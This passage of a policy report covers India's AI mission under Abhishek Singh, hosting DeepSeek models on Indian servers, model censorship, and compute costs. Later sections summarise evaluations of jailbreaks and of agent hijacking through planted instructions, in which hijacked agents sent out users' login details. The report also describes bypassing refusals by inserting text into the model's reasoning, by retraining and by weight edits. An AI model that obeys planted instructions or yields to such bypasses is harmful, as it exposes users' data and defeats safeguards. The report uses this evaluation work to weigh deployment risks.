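# Abhishek Singh on open-source models, DeepSeek and low-cost AI for India

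## Abhishek Singh's role and what DeepSeek released

Abhishek Singh is an Indian civil servant who was running the IndiaAI Mission, the government's artificial intelligence programme, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released two cheap, freely downloadable language models in December 2024 and January 2025. He wants India to have AI systems that can be "hosted, audited, and governed within national jurisdiction", he wrote in an article for the publisher Elets Technomedia, though he was referring to India's own models. He has made no known statement about running DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. Kowatek's *India lauds Chinese AI lab DeepSeek* reports that this plan came from his minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw. In an interview for Outlook Business, *IndiaAI Mission Set to Simplify the Common Man's Life Just Like UPI*, Singh argued that a country with a lunar mission can also compete in AI,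 and said that Indian startups can rent computing power for about $1 an hour, compared with a world price of $3. He told the trade magazine Voice&Data that the models his programme funded would be open source, and that poorer countries could copy India's way of sharing computing power and data.

### Offices and powers

Singh entered the Indian Administrative Service, the corps that supplies most of the country's senior officials, in 1995. He studied at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Kanpur and at Harvard's Kennedy School, and worked in the states of Nagaland and Uttar Pradesh, according to the World Economic Forum's profile, *Abhishek Singh*. He later moved into government technology, where he led MyGov, a platform where citizens comment on policy; the National e-Governance Division, which builds digital services for other departments; and Karmayogi Bharat, which trains civil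 servants online. He was an additional secretary at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), and came to head the National Informatics Centre, the government's own computing service, alongside the IndiaAI Mission.

As an additional secretary at MeitY, Singh ranked one step below the secretary, S. Krishnan, who ran the ministry and answered to its minister, Vaishnaw. Singh's superiors made the large decisions. The cabinet approved the mission and its budget, and Vaishnaw announced its new computing capacity and its search for Indian models on 30 January 2025, with Singh in attendance, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). Singh carried out those decisions as head of IndiaAI, a division of a company under the ministry. IndiaAI issued the tender for computing power, and Singh oversaw the review of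 proposals for Indian models. In February 2025 he said that the ministry had brought in professors from Berkeley and Stanford because it might lack the expertise to judge such work, as Storyboard18 (2025) reported. This suggests that he had considerable discretion over tenders and reviewers, but little over questions such as whether India should host a Chinese model.

Singh no longer holds the job. The confusion over his title comes from *Looking Forward to Advancing New Delhi Summit Commitments with Switzerland*, an interview by Swissnex, the Swiss government's network for science and innovation abroad. The headline calls him "Ex Additional Secretary", while the introduction still gives him the post. He refers to the New Delhi AI summit of February 2026 as "last month", so he was speaking in March. On 31 March 2026 a cabinet committee ordered his transfer to the National Testing Agency,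 which runs India's largest entrance exams, as Business Today (2026) reported. He became its director general, and the government temporarily raised that post to the rank and pay of a secretary, according to *Abhishek Singh appointed director general of National Testing Agency*. He was still there in mid-September, when he set out a plan in Hindustan Times' *NTA aims to export Indian exam system as global 'digital public good'* (2026) to offer the system to other countries.

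His old post at the mission was then vacant for two months. In early June the government gave it to Saurabh Vijay, who also heads the authority that issues India's national identity numbers, according to Indian Mandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026). Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, became chief operating officer at the same time.

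Singh's remarks on Indian models, cheap computing and open source therefore belong almost entirely to the period before April 2026. The occasions include:

- 27 January 2025: a speech at the opening of an AI centre in GIFT City, Gujarat, which StartupTalky's *MeitY Requests Ideas for Developing India's Own AI Foundation Paradigm* covered.
- After 30 January 2025, exact date unknown: an online question session for would-be model builders, the subject of Outlook Business' *AI Models Seeking Govt Funding Must Address Sector Specific Problems*.
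- 27 February 2025: a public conversation at a conference of digital news publishers in New Delhi.
- Late February or early March 2025: the interview with Outlook Business about the mission's progress.
- April 2025: remarks at the Startup Mahakumbh, a trade fair for young companies, in Outlook Business' *Govt to finalise first set of proposals*.
- Before the February 2026 summit, exact date unknown: his article for Elets Technomedia.
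- 6 February 2026: an episode of a government question-and-answer programme, which Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit to Unite Nations, Innovators and Citizens* (2026) describes.
- February 2026, shortly before the summit: the interview with Voice&Data.
- March 2026: the interview with Swissnex.

### The IndiaAI Mission in January 2025

The cabinet approved the mission on 7 March 2024, with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is ten million, so this was about $1.2 billion at early 2025 exchange rates. The breakdown below comes from *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), the ministry's written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament.

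| Part of the mission | What it pays for | Budget (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | Access to 10,000 or more graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run models | 4,563.36 |
| Innovation Centre | Indian foundation models, meaning large models that others can adapt to many tasks | 1,971.37 |
| Startup Financing | Support for AI companies at every stage | 1,942.50 |
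| FutureSkills | Fellowships, and data laboratories in smaller cities | 882.94 |
| Application Development | AI tools for health, farming, government and similar uses | 689.05 |
| Datasets Platform | A single point of access to public data | 199.55 |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools against bias, audits of algorithms, guidelines | 20.46 |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 |

Computing power takes 44 per cent of the money, foundation models 19 per cent and safety 0.2 per cent. The plan is based on the belief that Indian developers lacked chips more than anything else. That belief was common in March 2024, but DeepSeek made it much more debatable ten months later.

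The roughly 18,000 GPUs that officials often say India had "secured" by January 2025 were offered for rent by private cloud companies, not bought by the government. Nineteen firms applied when the government asked for offers, and ten passed the technical review. The lowest bid for each type of chip set the price, and other qualified firms could join by matching it. The mission pays up to 40 per cent of an eligible user's bill. The lowest hourly bid for one common version of Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train large models, was Rs 170, or about $2. The full subsidy lowers that to Rs 102, or about $1.20, so Singh's figure of $1 an hour is close to what a subsidised user pays but well below what the supplier receives.

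Together the bidders offered 18,693 GPUs, against a target of 10,000. A month later, Singh told the publishers' conference that companies had installed 14,000 of them.

IndiaAI had published the tender in August 2024, so none of this was a response to DeepSeek, which released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Officials opened the price bids two days after that release. It is less clear whether the effort to build an Indian model was a response. In GIFT City on 27 January, Singh spoke of a call for proposals, which Vaishnaw formally launched three days later. According to StartupTalky, Singh said that China now had DeepSeek while India relied on foreign models, and warned that systems trained on Western data could give answers that did not suit Indian languages and conditions. By April, he was saying that people had seen China produce DeepSeek and wanted to know when India would have its own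 model. The mission had about 200 proposals by then.

In January the mission had no large model to show. India already had some language models. A backgrounder from PIB, the government's press office, lists several, including Everest 1.0, which covers 35 Indian languages. A group of universities led by IIT Bombay was also building a model called BharatGen, with Rs 235 crore of public money from outside the mission. The mission itself had only invited proposals. Applicants could propose large or small models and ask for grants, computing credits or investment, but the models had to be trained on Indian data. Singh told applicants that a consortium could include foreign members as long as a single Indian entity ended up with the model, and that the builders would keep the intellectual property. Vaishnaw expected at least six developers to produce foundation models within ten months, Business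 Standard (2025) reported.

### V3, R1 and the fall in share prices

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 with money from the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer (World Economic Forum, 2025). In December 2024 the company released V3, a general-purpose language model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. V3 has a "mixture-of-experts" design, so it uses only about 37 billion of those parameters for each fragment of text it handles. This saves a great deal of computation, but the machine must still hold all 671 billion in memory.

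R1 followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek started from the base version of V3 and trained it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems with answers a computer could check, and the training reinforced whatever had led to correct answers. R1 works through a long series of written steps before it answers. According to the World Economic Forum, its reasoning and mathematics appeared comparable to those of other leading models. DeepSeek also released six much smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs, a technique called distillation. Unlike the full model, these run on modest hardware.

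Markets took a week to react. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store, as Vengattil and Mandayam reported for Reuters. On 27 January, the day Singh was speaking in GIFT City, Nasdaq companies lost more than $1 trillion in value, according to Rahul Batra of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. Nvidia alone lost nearly $600 billion. Investors had valued it on the assumption that better AI would require ever more of its chips, and that only a few very rich American companies could afford to compete. DeepSeek, a Chinese newcomer, put both assumptions in doubt with a strong model that reportedly cost about $5.5 million to train.

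The Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog (2025), concluded that DeepSeek had shown that good models need far fewer resources than people had thought. That may be right, but the fall in share prices is weak evidence for it because it reflects only investors' fears on one day. Batra also mentions reports that Liang had stockpiled between 10,000 and 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export controls cut off the supply. If those reports are accurate, DeepSeek used its hardware efficiently but was not especially short of it. The difference matters for India because the upper figure is more than twice the number of GPUs that all the mission's bidders had offered in total.

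### Open weights, open source and the app

DeepSeek's models are more accurately called open-weight than "open source", the term news reports and officials usually used. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, or weights, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them, but it did not publish the training data. Without that data, R1 does not meet the standard that Y. Kiran Chandra, founder of the Indian software group Swecha, described to Business Standard: a truly open-source model must have public algorithms, datasets, weights and source code.

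An Indian laboratory that downloads R1 can run it without asking DeepSeek, train it further on Hindi or Tamil text, or use its answers to train a smaller model. The laboratory cannot inspect R1's training data, so it cannot trace a false or slanted answer back to its source. It also cannot rebuild the model from scratch. Singh told Voice&Data that the models his mission funded would be "open source and available to the ecosystem", but did not say whether their builders would also have to publish the training data.

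DeepSeek runs its app as a service, so whatever a user types goes to the company's servers. The model's weights, by contrast, are files that an Indian firm can copy to its own machines and use to answer users' questions without sending anything to China. Bhavish Aggarwal, founder of the Indian AI company Krutrim, made this distinction soon after R1 appeared. He urged caution about the app but recommended the model, provided that it ran securely on Indian servers. According to Outlook Business' *India Can Use DeepSeek Model to Leapfrog AI Progress*, he announced at the same time that Krutrim had already deployed the full 671-billion-parameter version of R1 on H100 chips.

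## Running DeepSeek and other open-weight models on Indian servers

The case for running DeepSeek's models in India depends on the difference between the company's app and its downloadable weights.

If a loan officer in Nagpur pastes a customer's income records into DeepSeek's own app and asks for a summary, the records travel to DeepSeek's servers, where the company can screen them before they reach the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents such a screen in DeepSeek's service for programmers. When R1 was asked in Chinese about 646 politically sensitive topics, the service returned only an error message, "Content Exists Risk", for some of them. An ordinary request passes the screen, and R1 writes the summary. DeepSeek then has both the records and the summary, and because the company is in Hangzhou, an Indian regulator has little power over how long it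 keeps them or who else reads them.

If the officer instead uses a copy in an Indian data centre, the records go to the Indian company that runs it. The model runs on that company's chips, and DeepSeek does not learn of the query. The weights are a file of numbers and cannot send data by themselves. An Indian court can order the host to protect, produce or delete the records. The host can also retrain the model, remove DeepSeek's screen, and keep running the model if DeepSeek closes its service.

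Even organisations with reason to distrust Chinese suppliers run Chinese models this way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, ran DeepSeek's newest model on cloud chips for NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers, one of which powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 conversations a day.

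### The minister's plan and the companies that acted on it

Vaishnaw made the privacy argument on 30 January 2025, telling reporters that DeepSeek was open source and that "we are very soon going to host DeepSeek on Indian servers", as India had already done with Meta's Llama. According to Telangana Today's *Indian servers to soon host Chinese AI platform DeepSeek* (2025), his teams had worked out how many servers this would take, and the government would test any app that needed a security check. Nandini Singh's *India to host DeepSeek on its servers to address privacy concerns* (2025) adds that he expected hosting to help with compliance with Indian rules.

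Abhishek Singh has made no known comment on that plan, but a few weeks later Outlook Business asked him how the mission's support for open-source systems fitted with India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act. He replied that compliance was "mandatory, regardless of whether a solution is open-source or proprietary", for any system that handled personal data. Vaishnaw, the minister, had talked as if moving the model to India would take care of privacy, but on Singh's account the move mainly determines who has to obey the law. Parliament had passed the act in 2023, but its main duties were not yet in force when Singh spoke.

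On 29 January, the day before Vaishnaw's announcement, the finance ministry asked employees not to use AI tools such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices, because of the risk to confidential documents. Three officials confirmed that the advisory was genuine, according to Dawn's *India's finance ministry asks employees to avoid AI tools like ChatGPT, DeepSeek* (2025). The advisory can be consistent with the plan to host DeepSeek on Indian servers. The ministry feared that documents would end up on someone else's servers, and it named an American product alongside the Chinese one. Local hosting solves only part of that problem, because a budget paper that an official pastes into a private Indian company's chatbot has also left the ministry, and the advisory's wording is broad enough to cover that. For government papers, a copy of the model on the government's own machines would be safer.

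It is unclear whether the government ever set up its own copy of DeepSeek. The copies that appeared in the following days belonged to private companies. Yotta Data Services, which runs data centres, announced a free chatbot called myShakti on 4 February. Yotta (2025) said its staff had built the service in four days, on 128 H100 chips, and that the service would process data only in India. Its chairman, Darshan Hiranandani, called it a response to Vaishnaw's "clarion call". Krutrim sold developers access to DeepSeek models through its cloud. Aggarwal advertised the price as the lowest in the world, according to Outlook Business' *Hiranandani’s Yotta starts AI chatbot by deploying DeepSeek on Indian servers*.

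Data that stays in India can still leak. In *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?* (November 2026), Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan described underground markets that sell prompts and answers taken from companies that host models, reportedly for about $1,000 a terabyte. Some of the files contain passwords for code repositories and the network addresses of banks' core systems. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan argue that India has no mature security standard for such hosts and few firms that could check them. Their article is an opinion piece, and they do not accuse any Indian host of a leak. But they identify a gap in the case for hosting models in India, because a server's location does little to help customers whose records have been sold to criminals.

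### Censorship and security faults in the weights

Local hosting also does not change the model's trained behaviour. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed evidence on R1 in *R1dacted*. They took 96 sensitive topics from an archive of articles that censors had removed from the Chinese internet, and collected questions on them from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They removed any question that other companies' models flagged as unsafe, then kept the 10,030 that R1 would not answer properly. In 97 per cent of these cases R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and produced a stock statement praising China, and in the rest it refused outright.

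Since the researchers had picked those questions because R1 censored them, the total says nothing about how often censorship occurs. For that they wrote 30 fresh questions on each topic. R1 censored every one of them on 66 of the 96 topics. The original set is more useful for comparing languages and models:

| Model and conditions | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|
| R1, English | 100% (by selection) |
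| R1, Chinese translation | 99.6% |
| R1, Korean translation | 81.3% |
| R1, Farsi translation | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, English | 13.4% |
| Six small models distilled from R1, English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

V3's low figure suggests that DeepSeek added most of the censorship while turning its base model into R1. The researchers tested no Indian language, and the drop in Farsi shows that English results are a poor guide to other languages. Answers from Alibaba's models also varied by language. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3 defended China's conduct in Xinjiang in English but cited human rights groups' criticisms in Hindi. When asked about China's international reputation, the older Qwen2.5 mentioned criticisms in English but none in Hindi.

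The China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media and published that report, had earlier tried both Indian services. It concluded that myShakti, which its owner advertised as sovereign, ran a smaller DeepSeek model than R1, apparently without any retraining. The chatbot described China's record in Xinjiang as one of "significant achievement and progress". When asked several times who owns Demchok, a disputed area on the Himalayan border, it sometimes named India and sometimes repeated Beijing's claim that the area had been Chinese since ancient times. These answers are hard to reconcile with the tiny rates that Naseh and colleagues measured in the distilled models. The difference may come from the model or the method, because the China Media Project did not identify the version it tested and asked each question only a few times.

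Security is a separate problem. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* include:

- **Jailbreaking**, or wording a request so as to get round a model's safeguards. With a common technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models.
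- **Hijacking**, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while it works. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow them.
- **Political narratives.** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party claims.

The hijacking result matters most for India because it weakens the privacy argument for local hosting. An agent with access to email and files can send data out, unlike a model that only answers questions. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent out users' login details. An Indian bank that gave a locally hosted DeepSeek agent such access could lose data even though the server is in India.

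CAISI is not a neutral party, since it did the work under President Trump's AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary presented the findings as proof that "American AI dominates". But other evidence supports its jailbreaking result. Colville and colleagues used simple tricks to get instructions for making explosives and poisons from DeepSeek's chatbot, and they report that DeepSeek has acknowledged that open models face more severe jailbreaking problems than closed ones.

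The models have since changed. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covered only capability and cost, but *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested political content. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96 per cent of harmless political requests but only 18 per cent of those critical of China, the largest gap among 19 models. The gap for V4 Pro was 55 points. In the same test, Moonshot, another Chinese developer, blocked 55 of 200 China-critical requests at its own servers before its Kimi K3 model could respond. A locally hosted copy would not have that block.

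### How much further training removes

A host can get past most of R1's refusals without retraining the model. Naseh and colleagues inserted the words "Okay, the user is asking" at the start of R1's written reasoning, repeating them where necessary, and got full answers to 97.9 per cent of the censored questions. Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics. Its version, R1-1776, censored none of the 10,030 questions.

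Full answers can still be wrong, so the researchers had two OpenAI models choose the more accurate answer from each pair, one from the prodded original and one from R1-1776. GPT-4.1 preferred the original 58 per cent of the time and o3 62.5 per cent. In one case, R1-1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. AI judges make mistakes too, so the margin should be read with some caution, but the results show no sign that retraining made R1 more accurate.

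Slanted answers are harder to remove than refusals. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested a Qwen model before and after an edit to its weights that suppresses refusals. The edited model answered every question about 1989 but still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. Adding a four-sentence instruction at the start of each conversation moved it almost all the way to Taiwan's position. Ko sits in Taiwan's parliament and the test did not include DeepSeek, but a host could easily try a similar instruction.

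Such fixes may not hold everywhere. Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, several of which had retrained Chinese originals, and found none entirely free of Beijing's official messages. A Malaysian model built on DeepSeek's V3 gave a balanced answer when asked about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", but gave the official line when the researchers typed "it's" for "its". The study was qualitative, with a few attempts at each question, and a Swedish agency concerned with foreign influence funded it. It is good evidence that faults survive retraining, but much weaker evidence of how often users would encounter them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reasonably describes R1's censorship as substantial but "partly editable".

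The host can also edit the model, and may have its own political reasons for doing so. When the China Media Project tested Krutrim's R1, the model answered sensitive questions about China in detail and described the disputed border as disputed. But it did not answer questions about Narendra Modi, even about who he is. Krutrim's home-grown model did answer a critical question about press freedom in India, which suggests the company treated the DeepSeek version differently. The China Media Project blames government pressure, citing a 2024 advisory for AI developers to keep their systems from threatening elections. That is plausible but unproven. The stock reply users received could have come from a simple filter in front of the model, and Krutrim may have been more cautious than any official required.

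### Sarvam's catalogue of Chinese models

The dispute returned in November 2026, after Singh had left the mission. Sarvam, a startup that the government supports to build an Indian model, launched Token Factory, which sells access to models running on computers in India. The catalogue includes Sarvam's own model and open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, and it set off an online backlash, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Sarvam Sells Access To Chinese AI Models; Triggers Online Backlash* (2026). That same week, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned against dependence on foreign models in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026).

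Some critics asked whether public money was paying for a business in Chinese models. The government denied any misuse, saying its support went to Indian models and Sarvam's commercial services were separate. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reported Sarvam's statement that the service ran on chips it had bought with private money, which, if true, answers the complaint about subsidies. The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it looks, because nobody in China can switch off a model that Sarvam already holds, though Sarvam does rely on Chinese laboratories for the next version.

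This matters less if a customer can easily switch models. Constantin reports that the American delivery company DoorDash told congressional investigators that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, though it could replace most of the others almost immediately. For the most sensitive work, the Indian government may avoid the problem by asking defence and aerospace bodies to prefer Indian models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026).

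## Whether India can build capable models cheaply

Singh has argued since early 2025 that India can afford to build good models, mainly because computing is cheap there. In his interview with Outlook Business, he said it cost $1 an hour in India and $3 elsewhere. A year later, in Voice&Data's *India AI Impact Summit Powering Inclusion at Global Scale*, he put the average Indian price at about Rs 65 (less than a dollar), compared with $2 to $3 abroad.

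He also cited India's record in space and payments, though not as proof that training could be cheap. When Outlook Business asked how an Indian model could compete with Google's in Indian languages, he said India had done well in hard fields, citing its lunar mission, satellites and nuclear research. He brought up the Unified Payments Interface, India's system for instant payments by phone, to explain how AI might reach ordinary people, such as a farmer calling to ask for crop prices at a particular market.

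The claim about cost came from Vaishnaw. In late January 2025 he answered critics of the mission's budget by citing DeepSeek's "$5.5 million and a very very powerful model", according to Business Recorder's *India IT minister praises DeepSeek's low-cost AI*. On 5 February he asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, why a country that had reached the moon at a fraction of the usual cost could not do the same with a language model, according to Storyboard18's *India can build low cost AI models just like Chandrayaan*. On an earlier visit Altman had called it "totally hopeless" to compete with his company on foundation models, but said Indians should try anyway. The moon comparison is weak because India's cheaper engineers lower the cost of a spacecraft built at home, but a large model also needs imported Nvidia chips, which are no cheaper in India.

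Singh said DeepSeek had created public pressure for an Indian model. "There was a lot of expectation," he said at the Startup Mahakumbh in April 2025, according to Outlook Business.

### What an hour of computing costs

The same Outlook Business report attributes to a "Gupta", whom it never identifies, the claim that a 40 per cent subsidy reduces the price of a GPU from Rs 150 an hour to Rs 67. A 40 per cent subsidy would reduce it to Rs 90.

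The speaker probably mixed two prices. Rs 150 was roughly the rate Vaishnaw gave for high-end chips in January, according to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*. The average for all types of chip was about Rs 115, the government told the Rajya Sabha (2025) in March. Taking off 40 per cent leaves Rs 69, close to the Rs 67 Vaishnaw announced the same month, according to Daily Excelsior's *GPUs will be available at Rs 67/hr on IndiaAI compute portal*.

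The average price is a poor guide for anyone training a large model, because it includes cheaper chips. In July 2025 the government put the average subsidised price at Rs 65 but the price of an H100 at Rs 92, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). At about Rs 86 to the dollar, Rs 92 is $1.07, so Singh's first figure still held for the H100, but his later figure of Rs 65 is too low for that chip.

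His comparison with foreign prices is more generous to India. The $3 is close to what large American cloud companies charge by the hour. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), a research group at the Indian Institute of Science, found prices of $3.67 to $4.10 for an A100, an older chip, in a project that Amazon's cloud business helped to fund. But DeepSeek assumed $2 an hour when it calculated V3's cost. The Indian rate before the subsidy is Rs 150, or about $1.75, so most of India's advantage over DeepSeek's price comes from the public subsidy.

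### How DeepSeek reached $5.576 million

Vaishnaw's "$5.5 million" comes from DeepSeek's (2024) technical report on V3. The company counted the GPU-hours used in each stage of training and multiplied them by an assumed rental price per GPU-hour.

| Stage of training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which the model learns from 14.8 trillion fragments of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
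| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, which turns it into a useful assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, so the $2 is an assumed rent. The company said that the total covers only the final training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments. The total also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the cluster, and the further training that produced R1, the model that frightened investors. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI literacy consultancy, said in the BBC's *India seeks AI breakthrough* that "there was much more capital behind it".

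The reported hours themselves are credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours for V3, using standard formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the computation it needs. This estimate doesn't verify the reported figure, but it makes a wildly false one unlikely. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million hours, eleven times V3's reported total, on better chips for comparable or worse results, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

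Much of the saving came from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a small part of the model at a time. This design wastes hardware if a few of the model's specialised parts, called "experts", get most of the work. DeepSeek therefore gave each expert an adjustable score, lowering it when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was idle. The company also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than the usual 16-bit ones, and scheduled the work so that chips kept computing while data moved between them. Multi-head latent attention compresses what the model stores about earlier text, which mainly saves memory when people use the finished model.

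Post-training was cheap partly because of distillation. DeepSeek trained V3 on worked reasoning produced by a model from its R1 series, and the 5,000 hours in the table do not include making that teacher model. NITI Aayog (2025) praised distillation for bringing powerful AI to more users and devices. An Indian laboratory can do the same with R1, but somebody must first pay for a strong teacher. A laboratory that relies on the method will need another teacher when the first falls behind.

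India can copy the rest of these techniques for free because DeepSeek published them, but the company's experience is harder to copy. DeepSeek was also lucky that V3's training never failed badly enough that the engineers had to go back to an earlier version of the model, and a team attempting its first large run should not count on the same luck.

### The same run at Indian prices

At Singh's rate of $1 an hour, V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost about $2.8 million, or Rs 24 crore. That is little more than 1 per cent of what the mission set aside for foundation models.

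At the July 2025 price of Rs 92 an hour for an H100, the builder would pay about Rs 26 crore. If the subsidy was the usual 40 per cent, the government would add Rs 17 crore, bringing the total to about $5 million, close to DeepSeek's own figure of $5.576 million. The subsidy is worth having because it lets a startup do a large run it could not otherwise afford, but it does not show that India has found a cheaper way to train models.

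The builder would also need about 2,000 chips in one place, with fast connections between them, for eight weeks. In January 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) said that India's 18,693 GPUs were about nine times what DeepSeek had. The bureau was comparing chips of several kinds, spread across ten companies, with the one cluster on which DeepSeek trained V3.

By August 2026 the government had approved 9.318 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is enough for 3.3 training runs like V3's, not counting experiments, failed attempts or the extra hours slower chips would need. An equal split would give each project about 39,000 hours, or 1.4 per cent of one such run. That may be enough for many of them, since a hospital tool or a doctoral thesis does not require training a model like V3.

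The total seems to leave out the largest grant. Sarvam, the Bengaluru startup whose service for Chinese models caused the row of November 2026, received the use of 4,096 H100s for six months, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*. Running continuously, those chips would provide about 17.9 million GPU-hours, almost twice the official total for all 237 projects and more than six times what V3 needed.

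Reports also differ on how much money Sarvam received. Outlook Business gave its subsidy as Rs 98.68 crore, while PIB put its support at Rs 246.72 crore. The smaller sum is exactly 40 per cent of the larger, so it is probably the ordinary subsidy, and the larger sum is probably the whole computing bill. This fits Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, in which an unnamed person close to the scheme said builders of foundation models paid nothing for computing. The larger sum also works out at about Rs 138 per GPU-hour, near the full hourly price of a high-end chip.

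Sarvam's grant comes to about $29 million, five times DeepSeek's well-known figure. The grant is the more useful number for a minister planning a budget because it paid for more than one model and presumably for experiments and mistakes, whereas DeepSeek's figure covers only one successful training run.

### What the call for models produced

People had disagreed for some time about whether India should build a large model. The call for proposals on 30 January 2025 settled the dispute in favour of building one, according to The Diplomat's *India's AI Awakening* (2025). Global Policy's *Becoming "Global AI garage" or "Digital colony?* (2025) describes the decision as "largely reactive", and Singh's remark about public expectation gives that view some support.

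The mission had received 67 proposals within weeks and 506 by the end of April, when it had already chosen Sarvam as the first winner, according to Digital Terminal's *IndiaAI Mission Marks Milestone as National Compute Capacity Surpasses 34,000 GPUs*. In Digital India's *India Accelerates AI Self-Reliance*, the government promised a national model by the end of 2025. Sarvam announced its two large models shortly after that deadline, at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. By August the mission was supporting 20 proposals, 12 for large models that handle several kinds of data and eight for small language models. Developers it supported had also released speech models and a video generator.

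Sarvam needed the new models to repair its reputation. Its first major release, Sarvam M, was an adaptation of a model by the French company Mistral, and it was downloaded just 23 times in its first two days. The investor Deedy Das called this "embarrassing", according to *Modi's high-stakes push for sovereign AI faces reality check* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by ThePrint. Sarvam trained the new models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, from scratch and entirely in India on the mission's chips, according to the company's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. Both are mixture-of-experts models, with about 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and the larger one uses only about 10 billion at a time. It also uses a version of latent attention, a technique DeepSeek developed.

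The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis combines results from several tests into one general index. In April 2026 it published these scores in Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026):

| Model | How Sarvam made it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam M (23.6 billion parameters) | Adapted from Mistral Small | 8 |
| Sarvam 30B | Trained from scratch | 12 |
| Sarvam 105B | Trained from scratch | 18 |

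The improvement is real, but it does not prove that training from scratch works better than adaptation, because the best model is also more than four times the size of the first. Sarvam AI made a bolder claim in *sarvam-105b-fp8*, placing the 105B model "within a narrow margin of frontier models". Bloomberg's reporters still found a wide gap two months after the independent scores appeared.

Singh made a narrower claim to Swissnex in March 2026, that models from Sarvam and others, trained from scratch in Indian languages, were beating OpenAI and Gemini on "certain multilingual benchmarks". He did not name the benchmarks. A general index cannot test his claim, because a model could score poorly on it and still be the best available in Odia. In the same interview he conceded that India was "a bit behind" America and China, but predicted that it would catch up with the best.

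In November 2026, Soket Labs released EKA-1, which covers English and all 22 of India's officially recognised languages, and ZenteiQ released Dhīr in versions of two and five billion parameters, small enough to run offline on a phone, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). Chariot-1, a language model with a companion text-to-speech model, followed later that month.

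The most interesting evidence that India can build models cheaply comes from Chariot. Language models read text in fragments called tokens, each of which takes computation to process, and standard systems often split Indian scripts into many more tokens than English. Chariot's team mapped 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters, which cut the number of tokens by a factor of up to 2.5 compared with OpenAI's system. They reported results 5 to 8 per cent better in Indian languages for the same computation. They also trained three sizes of the model together, 62 per cent faster than training each separately. These savings do not depend on any subsidy, and other Indian developers could use the same methods. All the figures come from a ministry statement reported in IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026), and neither IANS report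 includes an independent test score.

### Build, adapt or spend far more

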